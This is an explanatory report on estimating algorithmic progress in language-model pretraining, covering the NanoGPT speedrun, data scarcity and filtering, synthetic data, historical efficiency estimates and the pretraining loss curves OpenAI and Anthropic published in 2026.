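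Their other reason is that small tests undervalue model research. Much of that research was meant to make large training runs possible rather than to save compute. As models and clusters grow, training becomes unstable and memory runs out, and many of the best-known innovations solved problems of this kind. These problems hardly arise at 10^19 FLOP, so a test at that scale shows almost none of the innovations' value. The largest pretraining runs use about 50 million times as much compute.

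The choice of benchmarks may also have favoured data. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a later analysis by one of Gundlach's group, considers a similar case, in which Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, matched the smallest GPT-2 model on a test called HellaSwag with about a tenth of the tokens by using FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. But that collection may simply resemble the test. The original GPT-2 was also trained on the same small dataset many times, so part of the gain came from having more unique text, not better text. The analysis puts the gain from quality alone at 2 to 4×. Patel and Han's 12.0× likewise includes the benefit of larger datasets, so it does not measure the effect of filtering alone.

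### Contests with a fixed target

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest, begun in May 2024, to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The target is the loss that Karpathy's replication of the smallest GPT-2 model reached. Because the hardware and target stay the same and every winner publishes their code, the contest provides an unusually complete record of what people can achieve through better methods alone.

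The first run in the contest took 45 minutes. By October 2026 contestants had set nearly 100 records and reduced the time to 39.9 seconds. Brunborg (2026), *N-gram hinted language modeling*, then cut it to 6.7 seconds, about 400 times as fast as the first run. Most of the earlier records cut the time by only 1 or 2%, through changes such as a better optimizer setting or a faster way of moving data between chips. Brunborg's record cut it by 83%, and the one before it by 41%.

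Brunborg's method uses the idle processors next to the GPUs to build a table, from 37 billion tokens, of which tokens most often follow a given sequence. During training, the model receives these likely continuations as hints and learns how much to rely on them. The hints help most with passages that recur only a few times on the web, such as quotations, which language models learn badly. On several such passages in the test text, including one from *Moby-Dick*, the loss was between 3.4 and 4.6 without hints and below 0.2 with them. However, most of the overall gain came from ordinary phrases.

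The new record is an improvement at the stated task, but it is probably weak evidence about AI in general. Looking up a continuation in the table lowers the loss but doesn't necessarily help the model solve unfamiliar problems. A large model also memorizes much of this material, so it may need the table less.

Even the earlier records are hard to convert into a rate of progress. The paper *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, which predates the last two records, estimates that nearly all of the speedup until then came from using fewer operations, and only a factor of 1.1 from running the same operations faster. It spreads the total gain of about 30× over seven years, because the contest started from methods similar to those of 2019, and this gives 1.6× a year. The contest itself took less than two years to produce that gain. Repeating the seven-year calculation with training times gives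 1.8× a year for the 39.9-second record and 2.4× for Brunborg's, so a single idea changes the estimate considerably.

The speedrun also rewards tricks that work only at one model size. Its founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the innovations are unlikely to scale. For 2019 to 2023, the records imply a gain of 6.8×, while experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply 2.85×. Over-optimization for the contest may explain part of the difference. But the gains were nearly as large when contestants applied the methods to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times the usual size. Developers have since used Muon, an optimizer that came out of the speedrun, to train very large models such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.

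AI systems can now enter such contests without human help. The company Prime Intellect had 18 models work on a version of the speedrun restricted to optimizers, for a total of 153 runs. According to its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, closing 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record in just under nine days. The next best model closed 54%. None beat the human record, although the models may have known some of the winning ideas from their training data.

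Results on a small fixed target are good evidence that methods can keep improving for years on unchanged hardware, but weak evidence about how fast they will improve at the scale used to train the most capable models.

### How much text there is

In the experiments so far, compute is scarce and text is plentiful. The largest developers may soon face the reverse. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the internet holds 200 to 500 trillion tokens of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of about 3% a year in web text and about 4× a year in pretraining compute as the reason for the study.

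How soon the text runs out depends on how many tokens developers use per parameter. At Hoffmann and colleagues' compute-optimal ratio of about 20, a run that used all 200 to 500 trillion tokens once would need between 1.2 × 10^28 and 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) puts the largest pretraining runs at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If training compute grows 4× a year, runs would reach that range in two to four years. But many developers train smaller models on much more text. At 600 tokens per parameter, the ratio of DeepSeek's V4, a run would use up the same stock at between 4 × 10^26 and 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, so the largest runs would already be close to the limit.

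Good text is even scarcer. The version of Common Crawl that Mohri and colleagues used, a public web archive that most training sets come from, contains about 240 trillion tokens. A popular filtered version keeps only 3.8 trillion, less than a fifth of the compute-optimal amount for a model with a trillion parameters.

### Getting more out of the same text

A developer short of data can train on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that this works well for about four passes, after which each further pass helps less and less. Kim and colleagues looked beyond repetition for the lowest loss that any amount of compute could produce from only 200 million tokens of web text.

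With standard methods, after too many passes the model began to memorize its training text and got worse on new text, which is called overfitting. Larger models did not help much either, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Two old techniques did help. The first was weight decay, which discourages memorization by continually shrinking the model's parameters. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that change, loss fell steadily as models grew, so they could extend the curve to estimate the loss of an infinitely large model. The second was ensembling, which means training several models from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the estimate for a single infinitely large model.

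| Method, using 200 million tokens | Lowest loss (estimated limit for the last two rows) | Data efficiency at that limit | Data efficiency of the best models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.75 | 1× | 1× |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29× | 2.09× |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17× | 3.75× |

Data efficiency here means how many times as much text standard training would need to reach the same loss. The last column is more reliable because it does not depend on extending curves to infinity. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar gains each time. Leading developers use thousands of times as much text, so it is uncertain whether their gains would be as large.

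These methods require an enormous amount of compute. For 200 million tokens, the compute-optimal model has about 10 million parameters. The largest single model had 140 times as many and went through the text eight times, using more than 1,000 times the compute of a compute-optimal run on the same text. Training an ensemble of five such models takes at least five times as much compute as training one. These methods are therefore useful to a developer with little text only if that developer has plenty of compute.

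They also don't remove the shortage for long. If compute grows 4× a year, the compute-optimal amount of text roughly doubles each year, so even the full 5.17× would cover only about two and a half years of growth.

Part of the extra compute is needed only during training. Kim and colleagues trained a single model of 300 million parameters on text from an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage while using an eighth of the compute to run. They also applied their methods to further training of an existing model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a model trained on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. Kim and colleagues report this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but the comparison favors the ensemble because the model trained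 on 73 billion tokens did not use smaller batches or repeated passes. Those two changes alone had raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 35.8%.

### Whether to filter

Mohri and colleagues tested whether discarding most of the available text is wasteful when text is scarce. They used random samples of Common Crawl, starting with 670 million tokens, and compared the full sample with five filtered versions. The strictest filter kept 2% of the text and the loosest kept about half. For each version, they trained models of various sizes for various lengths of time and recorded the lowest loss.

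Small models did best on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters that trained for long enough did better on the unfiltered sample than on text from any of the five filters. Large models even benefited from documents whose words Mohri and colleagues had shuffled. A shuffled sentence about Paris and France still contains both words, which is enough to suggest a connection. False statements would presumably do more harm. However, in a small check on a few subjects, documents that supported the correct answer to a test question were at least ten times as common as documents that contradicted it.

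This supports Patel and Han's suspicion that careful selection matters less for large models, but the point at which it stops mattering is far away. Mohri and colleagues used samples of up to 10 billion tokens to fit a formula for the compute at which unfiltered text overtakes RefinedWeb, a filtered version that keeps about 13%. For the whole of Common Crawl, the formula gives about 10^30 FLOP, though this requires extrapolating to 240 trillion tokens. That is 2,000 times their figure for today's largest runs and ten times one forecast for 2030. Filtering should continue to help until training runs reach that size, and for anyone with limited compute.

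Very strict filters may become harmful at much lower compute, because they leave so little text. *Introspective X Training* (2026) sorted training documents into quality tiers and gave each document a label the model could see. Models trained only on the best tier got worse beyond about 10^21 FLOP, apparently because they had used up its text. Models trained on all the tiers did better throughout, and their lead grew with compute. Labelling bad text instead of deleting it lets a model learn from it while still distinguishing it from better text.

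Some developers repeat high-quality text instead. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) trained two models on four passes through 570 billion tokens of such text, or 2.28 trillion tokens in total. It cites earlier work by the same team in which repeating good text beat a single pass through a larger but worse collection. This is consistent with Mohri and colleagues' result, because repetition starts to lose its value at about four passes, and the training used far less compute than those researchers expect unfiltered text to need to win.

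### Synthetic data

Developers can also use models to write new training text. The usual worry is that such text cannot add information, and several studies have found that models get worse when they train on the output of earlier models, an effect called model collapse.

Kim and colleagues found that the effect of training on generated text depends on the method. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on their 200 million tokens of real text and had it generate text freely. They then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the real and generated text. The new model reached a loss of about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained only on real text. They had estimated the same loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large single model. Keeping the real text in the mixture prevented collapse.

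The generated text contained no facts from outside the original 200 million tokens, so the second model must have learned more from the same data. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that the new model in effect combines what its teacher learned from the data with what it learns itself, as an ensemble would. If so, synthetic text of this kind is another way of using compute to improve data efficiency, and it should have the same limits. Text from a stronger model, or problems whose answers a computer can check, could add information that the original text lacks, but the experiment tested neither.

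Synthetic text is already common in training data. The second stage of training for the Loopie models used about 1.26 trillion tokens, including synthetic web pages and synthetic reasoning. But it is hard to tell how much the synthetic text contributed, because it was added together with new code, mathematics and other material.

Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, but they consider its usefulness a crucial question. The improvement in data that drove their results could continue if synthetic data can extend the supply of text without making models worse. Otherwise, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall, because developers can only keep improving their selection from a fixed stock of text for so long. They have no particular reason to think this will happen, but the published experiments, which used a few hundred million tokens, are too small to rule it out.

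## Estimates of algorithmic progress from the historical record

Researchers can estimate algorithmic progress without running experiments by studying released models, including very large ones, and working out how much less compute later models needed to reach the same performance. They need each model's release date, performance and training compute. Many developers keep the training compute secret, so the datasets are small and some of the compute figures are outsiders' guesses.

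Researchers mostly estimate algorithmic progress in one of two ways. They fit a scaling law in which efficiency improves with time, or they pick a level of performance and track the least training compute that any model has needed to reach it. The best-known estimates range from about 3× to 60× a year, partly because they measure different things.

### Adding time to the scaling law

The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They took the Chinchilla formula and assumed that every parameter and every token of training text becomes more useful each year, at a constant rate:

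L = L0 + P/(N·e^(gY))^a + Q/(D·e^(hY))^b

Y is the number of years since a reference date, g is the growth rate of parameter efficiency and h is the growth rate of data efficiency. Because training compute is roughly 6ND, a model trained Y years after the reference date performs like a model from that date trained with e^((g+h)Y) times as much compute.

Ho and colleagues fitted versions of this formula to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's loss on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They compared about 90 versions by how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7× reduction per year. The 95% confidence interval for the yearly reduction is 1.8× to 6.3×. Epoch AI later recalculated the interval with updated data and got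 1.5× to 64×.

The 22,000× figure in the previous section comes from extrapolating this trend from 2014 to 2023, at about 3× a year. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive. They never observed a gain of even 10,000× between actual models. Small differences in the yearly rate also compound, so over nine years the two ends of the original confidence interval give totals of about 190× and 17 million×. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, and Ho and colleagues calculate that compute and data accounted for 60–95% of the improvement in performance.

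### Tracking the cheapest model at each score

The highest of the main estimates comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which applies the second method to models from 2023 to 2025. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. The analysis combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, it finds the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to show how fast the required compute fell.

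The median across score levels was 16× a year. A weighted average, with weights the author chose by judgement, was about 60×. Each rate comes from a line through only two to eight models, and the rates run from 2× to 30,000× a year. The 30,000× line starts with Grok 3, on which xAI used a great deal of compute. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less. Algorithms did not improve that much in a week, but Grok 3 explains only part of the high rate, which is still over 3,000× without it. Allowing for such problems, the author estimates an overall rate of 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 200×.

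A comparison of two Alibaba models makes rapid progress more plausible. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a reduction of about 40× a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers, which made it more expensive to run on the same tasks, so part of the reduction in training compute came from a shift to inference compute.

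### Five answers from one dataset

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale, which Epoch AI later rescaled to make the ECI. They then assumed that

capability = k·ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of a model's methods and data. To estimate k, they used 12 of Meta's Llama models from three families. Models within a family share their methods and data, so differences in capability should come mainly from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Producing the same rise with compute alone would take a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

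The result is very sensitive to k. If extra compute buys little capability, better methods must explain more of the improvement. The first two Llama families imply 5× and 4× a year, but the third, Llama 3.1, implies 20×, and the paper offers no explanation for the difference. Other reasonable choices also changed the answer:

| Method in the *Rosetta Stone* paper | Progress per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
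| k from Llama families, most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| k from Llama families, models with the best methods | 9× | 3–40× |
| k from all models, ignoring date | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| Compute and date fitted together | 20× | 7–40× |
| Least compute at each capability level | 10× (median) | 2–400× |

The estimate in the last row comes from essentially the same method as MIRI's and has the same weakness. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, a fivefold gain in a month compounds to a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

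The *Rosetta Stone* paper estimates that leading models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and attributes 0.3 of those units to better methods and data. If training compute stopped growing, capability would therefore keep rising at a little over half the usual rate. This assumes that methods would improve just as fast without more compute, which the data could not test.

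### Catching up and moving ahead

The two methods can disagree even when the data are perfect. Suppose developers release four models, and that everyone knows their compute and scores exactly:

| Invented model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Small, 2023 | 10^23 | 25 |
| Large, 2023 | 10^24 | 40 |
| Small, 2024 | 10^23 | 40 |
| Large, 2024 | 10^25 | 60 |

The least compute needed to score 40 fell from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, so progress in catching up was 10× a year. Progress at the leading edge depends on how much compute the methods of 2023 would have needed to score 60. In 2023, ten times the compute added 15 points, so those methods would have scored 55 with 10^25 FLOP. The other 5 points would have taken 10^(5/15), or about 2.2, times as much compute, so the same four models show progress of about 2.2× a year at the leading edge.

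Distillation from stronger models also makes catching up easier. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of Google's BERT with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. MIRI deliberately counted distilled models, which affect how quickly a capability spreads. The *Rosetta Stone* paper left them out of its main estimate, but including them only changed the result from 6× to 5×. Developers often do not disclose distillation, so both estimates may include some distilled models.

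Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) provide a real example of the two definitions in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. After allowing for compute and for differences between developers, they found that models from the last part of the period were 7.5 times as efficient as those from the first, or about 3.4× a year. But the least compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold with small developers included. Over the 26 months from January 2023 to the end of the data, those declines average about 6× and 63× a year.

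The gap arises because the first method averages over models, while the second uses only the most efficient model at each date. Even after allowing for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. As developers release more models, the highest efficiency on record will tend to rise even if the typical model does not improve.

The average of 3.4× a year is also fairly uncertain. All of the gain came between the first and second of the study's three periods. Among the 122 models from major developers, the total gain was only about 2.2×, and the data were consistent with no gain.

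Mertens and colleagues also conclude that compute explains essentially all of the improvement from Llama 2 70B, the best model at the start of their data, to GPT-4.5, the best at the end. That conclusion depends on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times the figure Mohri and colleagues give for the largest pretraining runs. If the estimate were lower, better methods would explain more of the improvement, although the general pattern held when Mertens and colleagues removed models with outside compute estimates.

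### Tests and training stages

The measured gain also depends on the benchmark. Mertens and colleagues measured a gain of 11× on a mathematics test, instead of 7.5×. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models still described later ones well, but the limit for mathematical reasoning kept rising. This is evidence that progress at fixed compute is not rapid on every kind of task, so forecasters should be careful about applying a rate from mathematics to other tasks.

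Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a study of image recognition, found that even on a single benchmark, the choice of target score could change the estimated rate of algorithmic progress by a factor of about ten. An old method can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so the estimated gain from better algorithms is small. If the target is hard, the old method might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, and the estimated gain becomes enormous.

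The 2024 study measured pretraining loss, which doesn't capture post-training. MIRI and the *Rosetta Stone* paper used benchmark scores of finished models, which reflect many of the benefits of post-training. This difference alone could explain much of the gap. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought a gain of roughly 10× on some science and mathematics benchmarks. But public compute figures mostly cover pretraining, so a model looks more efficient than it is if its developer used a lot of compute on post-training.

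### Newer models are also bigger

Compute and release date rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Rosetta Stone* estimated progress at 2.7× a year when its fit ignored date and attributed most of the improvement to compute, but at 20× a year when the fit included date. Similarly, the 2024 study could not determine whether parameters or data had become more useful, because their combined effect was statistically distinguishable from zero but neither growth rate was on its own.

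Models trained with unusually small or large amounts of compute for their time would help separate the two effects. But developers have little reason to train such models, as a comment on *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out, and techniques designed for large models often do worse than older techniques at small scale.

The formula in the 2024 study also wrongly gives every developer the same efficiency in a given year. Mertens and colleagues found differences of up to 61×. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) worked out how this assumption can bias the estimate. If developers with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes some of the effect of their skill to data and understates algorithmic progress. If better methods let them use less data, the fit overstates progress. Either is plausible. In simulations with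 a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between skill and data produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%.

Experiments suggest that the 2024 estimate is too high. With methods held fixed, they give an exponent for data of about 0.37, while the historical fit gives about 0.04. The growth rate of data efficiency equals the time trend divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the growth rate nine times too large. Correcting the exponent would reduce growth in data efficiency from about 2.5× to about 1.1× a year. Whitfill presents this as a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the limited range of compute in their data.

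### How much progress happened only once

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that much of the measured progress came from one-off or scale-dependent improvements. He relies on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues in which the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data account for most of the gain. He also argues that the 2024 method can count the effect of scale as new algorithmic progress. If developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute, the Transformer's advantage over older designs might still have grown tenfold as models got larger. The method would count this as a tenfold algorithmic improvement, although nobody had improved an algorithm since 2018.

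A reader objected that the method should avoid this mistake because the data include models from different years with similar compute, and in Byrnes's example the later ones would be no better. The objection would hold if the formula fitted every design equally well, but the 2024 study used the same exponents for 103 Transformers and 127 other models. If Transformers gain more from compute than the other designs do, the fit can wrongly count part of that difference as progress over time. Versions with exponents that changed over time predicted the data about as well, so the historical record cannot settle whether the method avoids the mistake.

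The shared exponents may also explain why the study estimated the gain from switching to Transformers at only 7.2×, while Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a gain of 352×. In the formula, a Transformer lowered the loss by a fixed percentage, so its advantage could hardly grow with scale.

Byrnes guesses that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than 10×, or about 30% a year. He first guessed 3 to 5×, but raised the figure after readers listed innovations he had missed. He counts better data separately and considers it important. Engineering that makes better use of chips also helps, but the gains are limited because no chip can exceed full utilization.

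He also warns against counting the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilization falls from 60% to 40% because a larger number of chips is harder to coordinate, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might call this a 1.5× algorithmic gain. A forecaster who then multiplies it by the growth in chips would overstate effective compute. Byrnes suspects that such double counting inflates an estimate of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a similar figure of 3× a year, but for the cost of running models, so it does not confirm an estimate for training.

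As a check, Byrnes considered Karpathy's nanochat project, which matches GPT-2's performance for $73. The original cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. He divides the 600-fold saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from better use of the chips and 8× from better data. The split is guesswork, but excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100×, or 1.9× a year. Patel and Han's experiments gave the same rate. Both cases involve small models, where scale-dependent improvements contribute little.

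### Anson Ho's response

Anson Ho, first author on both the 2024 study and the *Rosetta Stone* paper, accepted much of this criticism in a February 2026 review for Epoch AI. He wrote that Whitfill's objection could be "quite a devastating rebuttal". He also doubted that algorithms alone had improved 10× a year, because that would imply a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have fairly similar designs. He thinks better data and scale-dependent improvements each explain part of the measured progress.

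But Ho does not think scale dependence explains everything. He is wary of how far Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated, and their results imply only 2.23× a year at 10^23 FLOP. Better data may not explain the rest either, since some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very rapid progress. His best guess is about 10× a year, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×.

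Ho doubts that so many methods would point to rapid progress by coincidence, but the methods are not independent. MIRI and the *Rosetta Stone* paper both used Epoch AI's compute estimates, and almost every study has to separate the effects of compute, date and developer skill. The agreement between methods is good evidence that efficiency has improved substantially, but weak evidence for a rate as high as 10×.

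Ho also gives an example closer to a fixed budget. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. If scores rise with compute as they did in earlier GPT models, the gap implies progress of 2 to 5× a year. This estimate relies on one pair of models and one benchmark, and by the time OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, it had much stronger models that could have helped it prepare training data.

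### Which rate to use

For forecasting how soon other developers will match an existing capability with less compute, a reasonable central estimate is that the compute required falls by about 10× a year, with a range of 3× to 60×. This estimate should include gains from distillation, because developers who are catching up will use it. It is not suitable for predicting how fast the best models will improve.

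For the most capable models, an estimate of 3× to 6× a year has better support, if training compute keeps growing roughly as it has. The 2024 study, the average in Mertens and colleagues and the main *Rosetta Stone* estimate all fall in or near that range. The statistical problems could make these estimates too high or too low, so a cautious forecaster should allow for 2× to 10×.

The rate should be lower for a frozen budget, because some past gains appeared only as training runs grew. Nanochat and the small-scale experiments suggest about 2× a year, and gpt-oss-20b suggests 2 to 5×. A range of 1.5× to 5× is defensible, though no historical study measured the frozen-budget rate directly. The frozen-budget example in the first section used 3× a year, which is within this range and multiplies effective compute by 81 after four years. Across the full range, effective compute would grow by anywhere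 from 5× to 625× over the same period.

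## Pretraining losses published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Historical estimates of algorithmic progress rely on public test scores and often on outsiders' guesses about compute. Developers can measure progress more directly from the pretraining losses of their base models, but they rarely publish these losses. OpenAI did so on November 22, 2026, and Anthropic did on December 4.

### OpenAI's record

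Pachocki released the log-perplexity, or loss, of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5 from 2022. OpenAI tested each model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, fitted the results with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year after it, which means perplexity fell by about 2% a year and then by about 14% a year.

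Thirteen models are too few to estimate two slopes very precisely. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work, puts the acceleration at 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend.

Zvi Mowshowitz compares individual models in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but had nearly the same loss. The improvement began with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 has a much lower loss than GPT-5.2. The loss of an unreleased internal model, which Cotra and Denain left out of their fit, was lower still. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

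GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. After GPT-4.5, OpenAI went back to smaller base models. The flat stretch in the published losses partly reflects that choice, so it is a poor guide to how fast pretraining could have improved.

### Anthropic's record

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with a loss curve for Anthropic's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different data and in different units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights.

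METR's researchers think Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than at OpenAI. Techkoll reports that they partly explain the difference by OpenAI's loss being fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The sevenfold acceleration therefore seems to be due in large part to OpenAI's slow progress before 2026, which makes it a poor guide to the whole industry.

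### Why a scaling law predicts a slowdown

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the same power law for reducible loss that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, R = A·C^(−α). If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, R shrinks by a constant percentage, so the absolute drop gets smaller each year. For example, if g is 12 and α is 0.154, the value from the 2022 Chinchilla fit, R falls by 32% a year. A reducible loss of 0.30 would drop by 0.095 in the first year, 0.065 in the second and 0.044 in the third.

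At any moment, loss falls at a yearly rate of α·ln(g)·R. R can only have shrunk since 2022, so if α stays the same, loss can fall seven times as fast only if ln(g) is at least seven times as large, which means raising the yearly growth factor g to at least the seventh power. The table shows how much growth in effective compute each size of acceleration would require.

| Yearly growth in effective compute before 2026 | Growth needed for a 4× faster fall | For a 7× faster fall | For a 10× faster fall |
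|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 2.1× | 3.6× | 6.2× |
| 1.5× | 5.1× | 17× | 58× |
| 3× | 81× | 2,187× | 59,049× |
| 12× | 20,736× | 36 million× | 62 billion× |

No developer can increase effective compute by a factor of millions in a year, so if the scaling law holds, the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models must have grown slowly until 2026. A sevenfold acceleration from 1.5× a year requires growth of only 17× a year, not far above the combined growth in compute and algorithms that forecasters commonly assume. The other possibilities are that new methods or data changed α, or that the measurement is flawed.

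### Two years of research at once

In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), argues that public information already explains most of the jump. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud dates from around March 2026, very close to the break in METR's fit.

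OpenAI would then have been able to apply two years of ordinary research at once, with more compute than its earlier pretraining runs had used. The commenter estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four months, so there would have been time for a few successive increases in scale, possibly overlapping. gw does not claim to be certain that this happened, but treats it as the default explanation and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

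This account explains why the break is so sharp, why GPT-4.5 did so well for its date, and why Anthropic's curve bends less. It also implies that the pace of 2026 will not last, because OpenAI can use up a backlog only once. METR's two slopes imply a total drop of about 0.19 between late 2022 and November 2026, or a little under 0.05 a year. If the account is right, progress in later models should slow towards roughly that rate.

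Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster, which a backlog at OpenAI doesn't explain. Both companies may have gained from better training data, which mattered more than better model designs in Patel and Han's small experiments. AI systems may also have helped. Davidson (2026) reports in *Updates from METR report* that METR thinks AI systems caused most of a roughly twofold speedup in Anthropic's progress.

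### Tokenizers and the choice of test text

Loss per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and GPT-4o switched to o200k, which has a vocabulary about twice as large. OpenAI may not have corrected for the switch.

A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer pieces, each of which is harder to predict. If a model has a loss of 0.50 per token on a file of 1,000 tokens, its total loss is 500. If a new tokenizer splits the file into 900 tokens, a model that predicts the whole file equally well still has a total loss of 500, but its loss per token is 0.56. An uncorrected switch to a larger vocabulary would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and later models, making the early slope look too shallow. A tokenizer change could have produced the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 only if OpenAI switched again, to a tokenizer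 that splits text into more pieces.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. One of his concerns is that developers now train their models more heavily on code, which would lower loss on OpenAI's code without an equal improvement elsewhere. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against this. He measured the losses of 19 publicly downloadable models on web text, code and miscellaneous text, all newer than the models' training data. A model's losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and his main result hardly depended on which one he used. However, those models came from other developers, so OpenAI's could still be an exception.

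OpenAI has acknowledged that its test set is small. All the models were tested on the same code, so an unusually easy sample would have lowered all their losses, and random error is probably not the main problem. A small sample from one company is more worrying if recent models have trained on similar code.

### Data that would separate the explanations

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) wished for the same chart with training FLOP in place of dates, which would be the most useful addition. If old and new models lay on one curve, extra compute would explain the improvement. If the 2026 models had a lower loss than the old curve predicts for their compute, algorithms or data must have improved.

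OpenAI could separate the effects of algorithms and data by training an old design on its new data and a new design on its old data, as Patel and Han did with public models. Results on ordinary web text, measured per character instead of per token, would address the concerns about code and tokenizers. Knowing when OpenAI made its main research advances would also help, because an improvement found in 2024 and first used in 2026 is not a sign of faster research in 2026.

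### The same loss, different capabilities

OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that they scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Much of that 22-point gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that the scores of the most capable models rise by 16.6 points a year, so the gain equals about 16 months of progress at that rate.

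Kaplan says more generally that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capabilities, as measured by the ECI and in other ways, but hardly changed loss. He still considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A forecaster who used only OpenAI's loss record would have expected very little progress from the company between 2023 and 2025, when its models learned to solve much harder problems.

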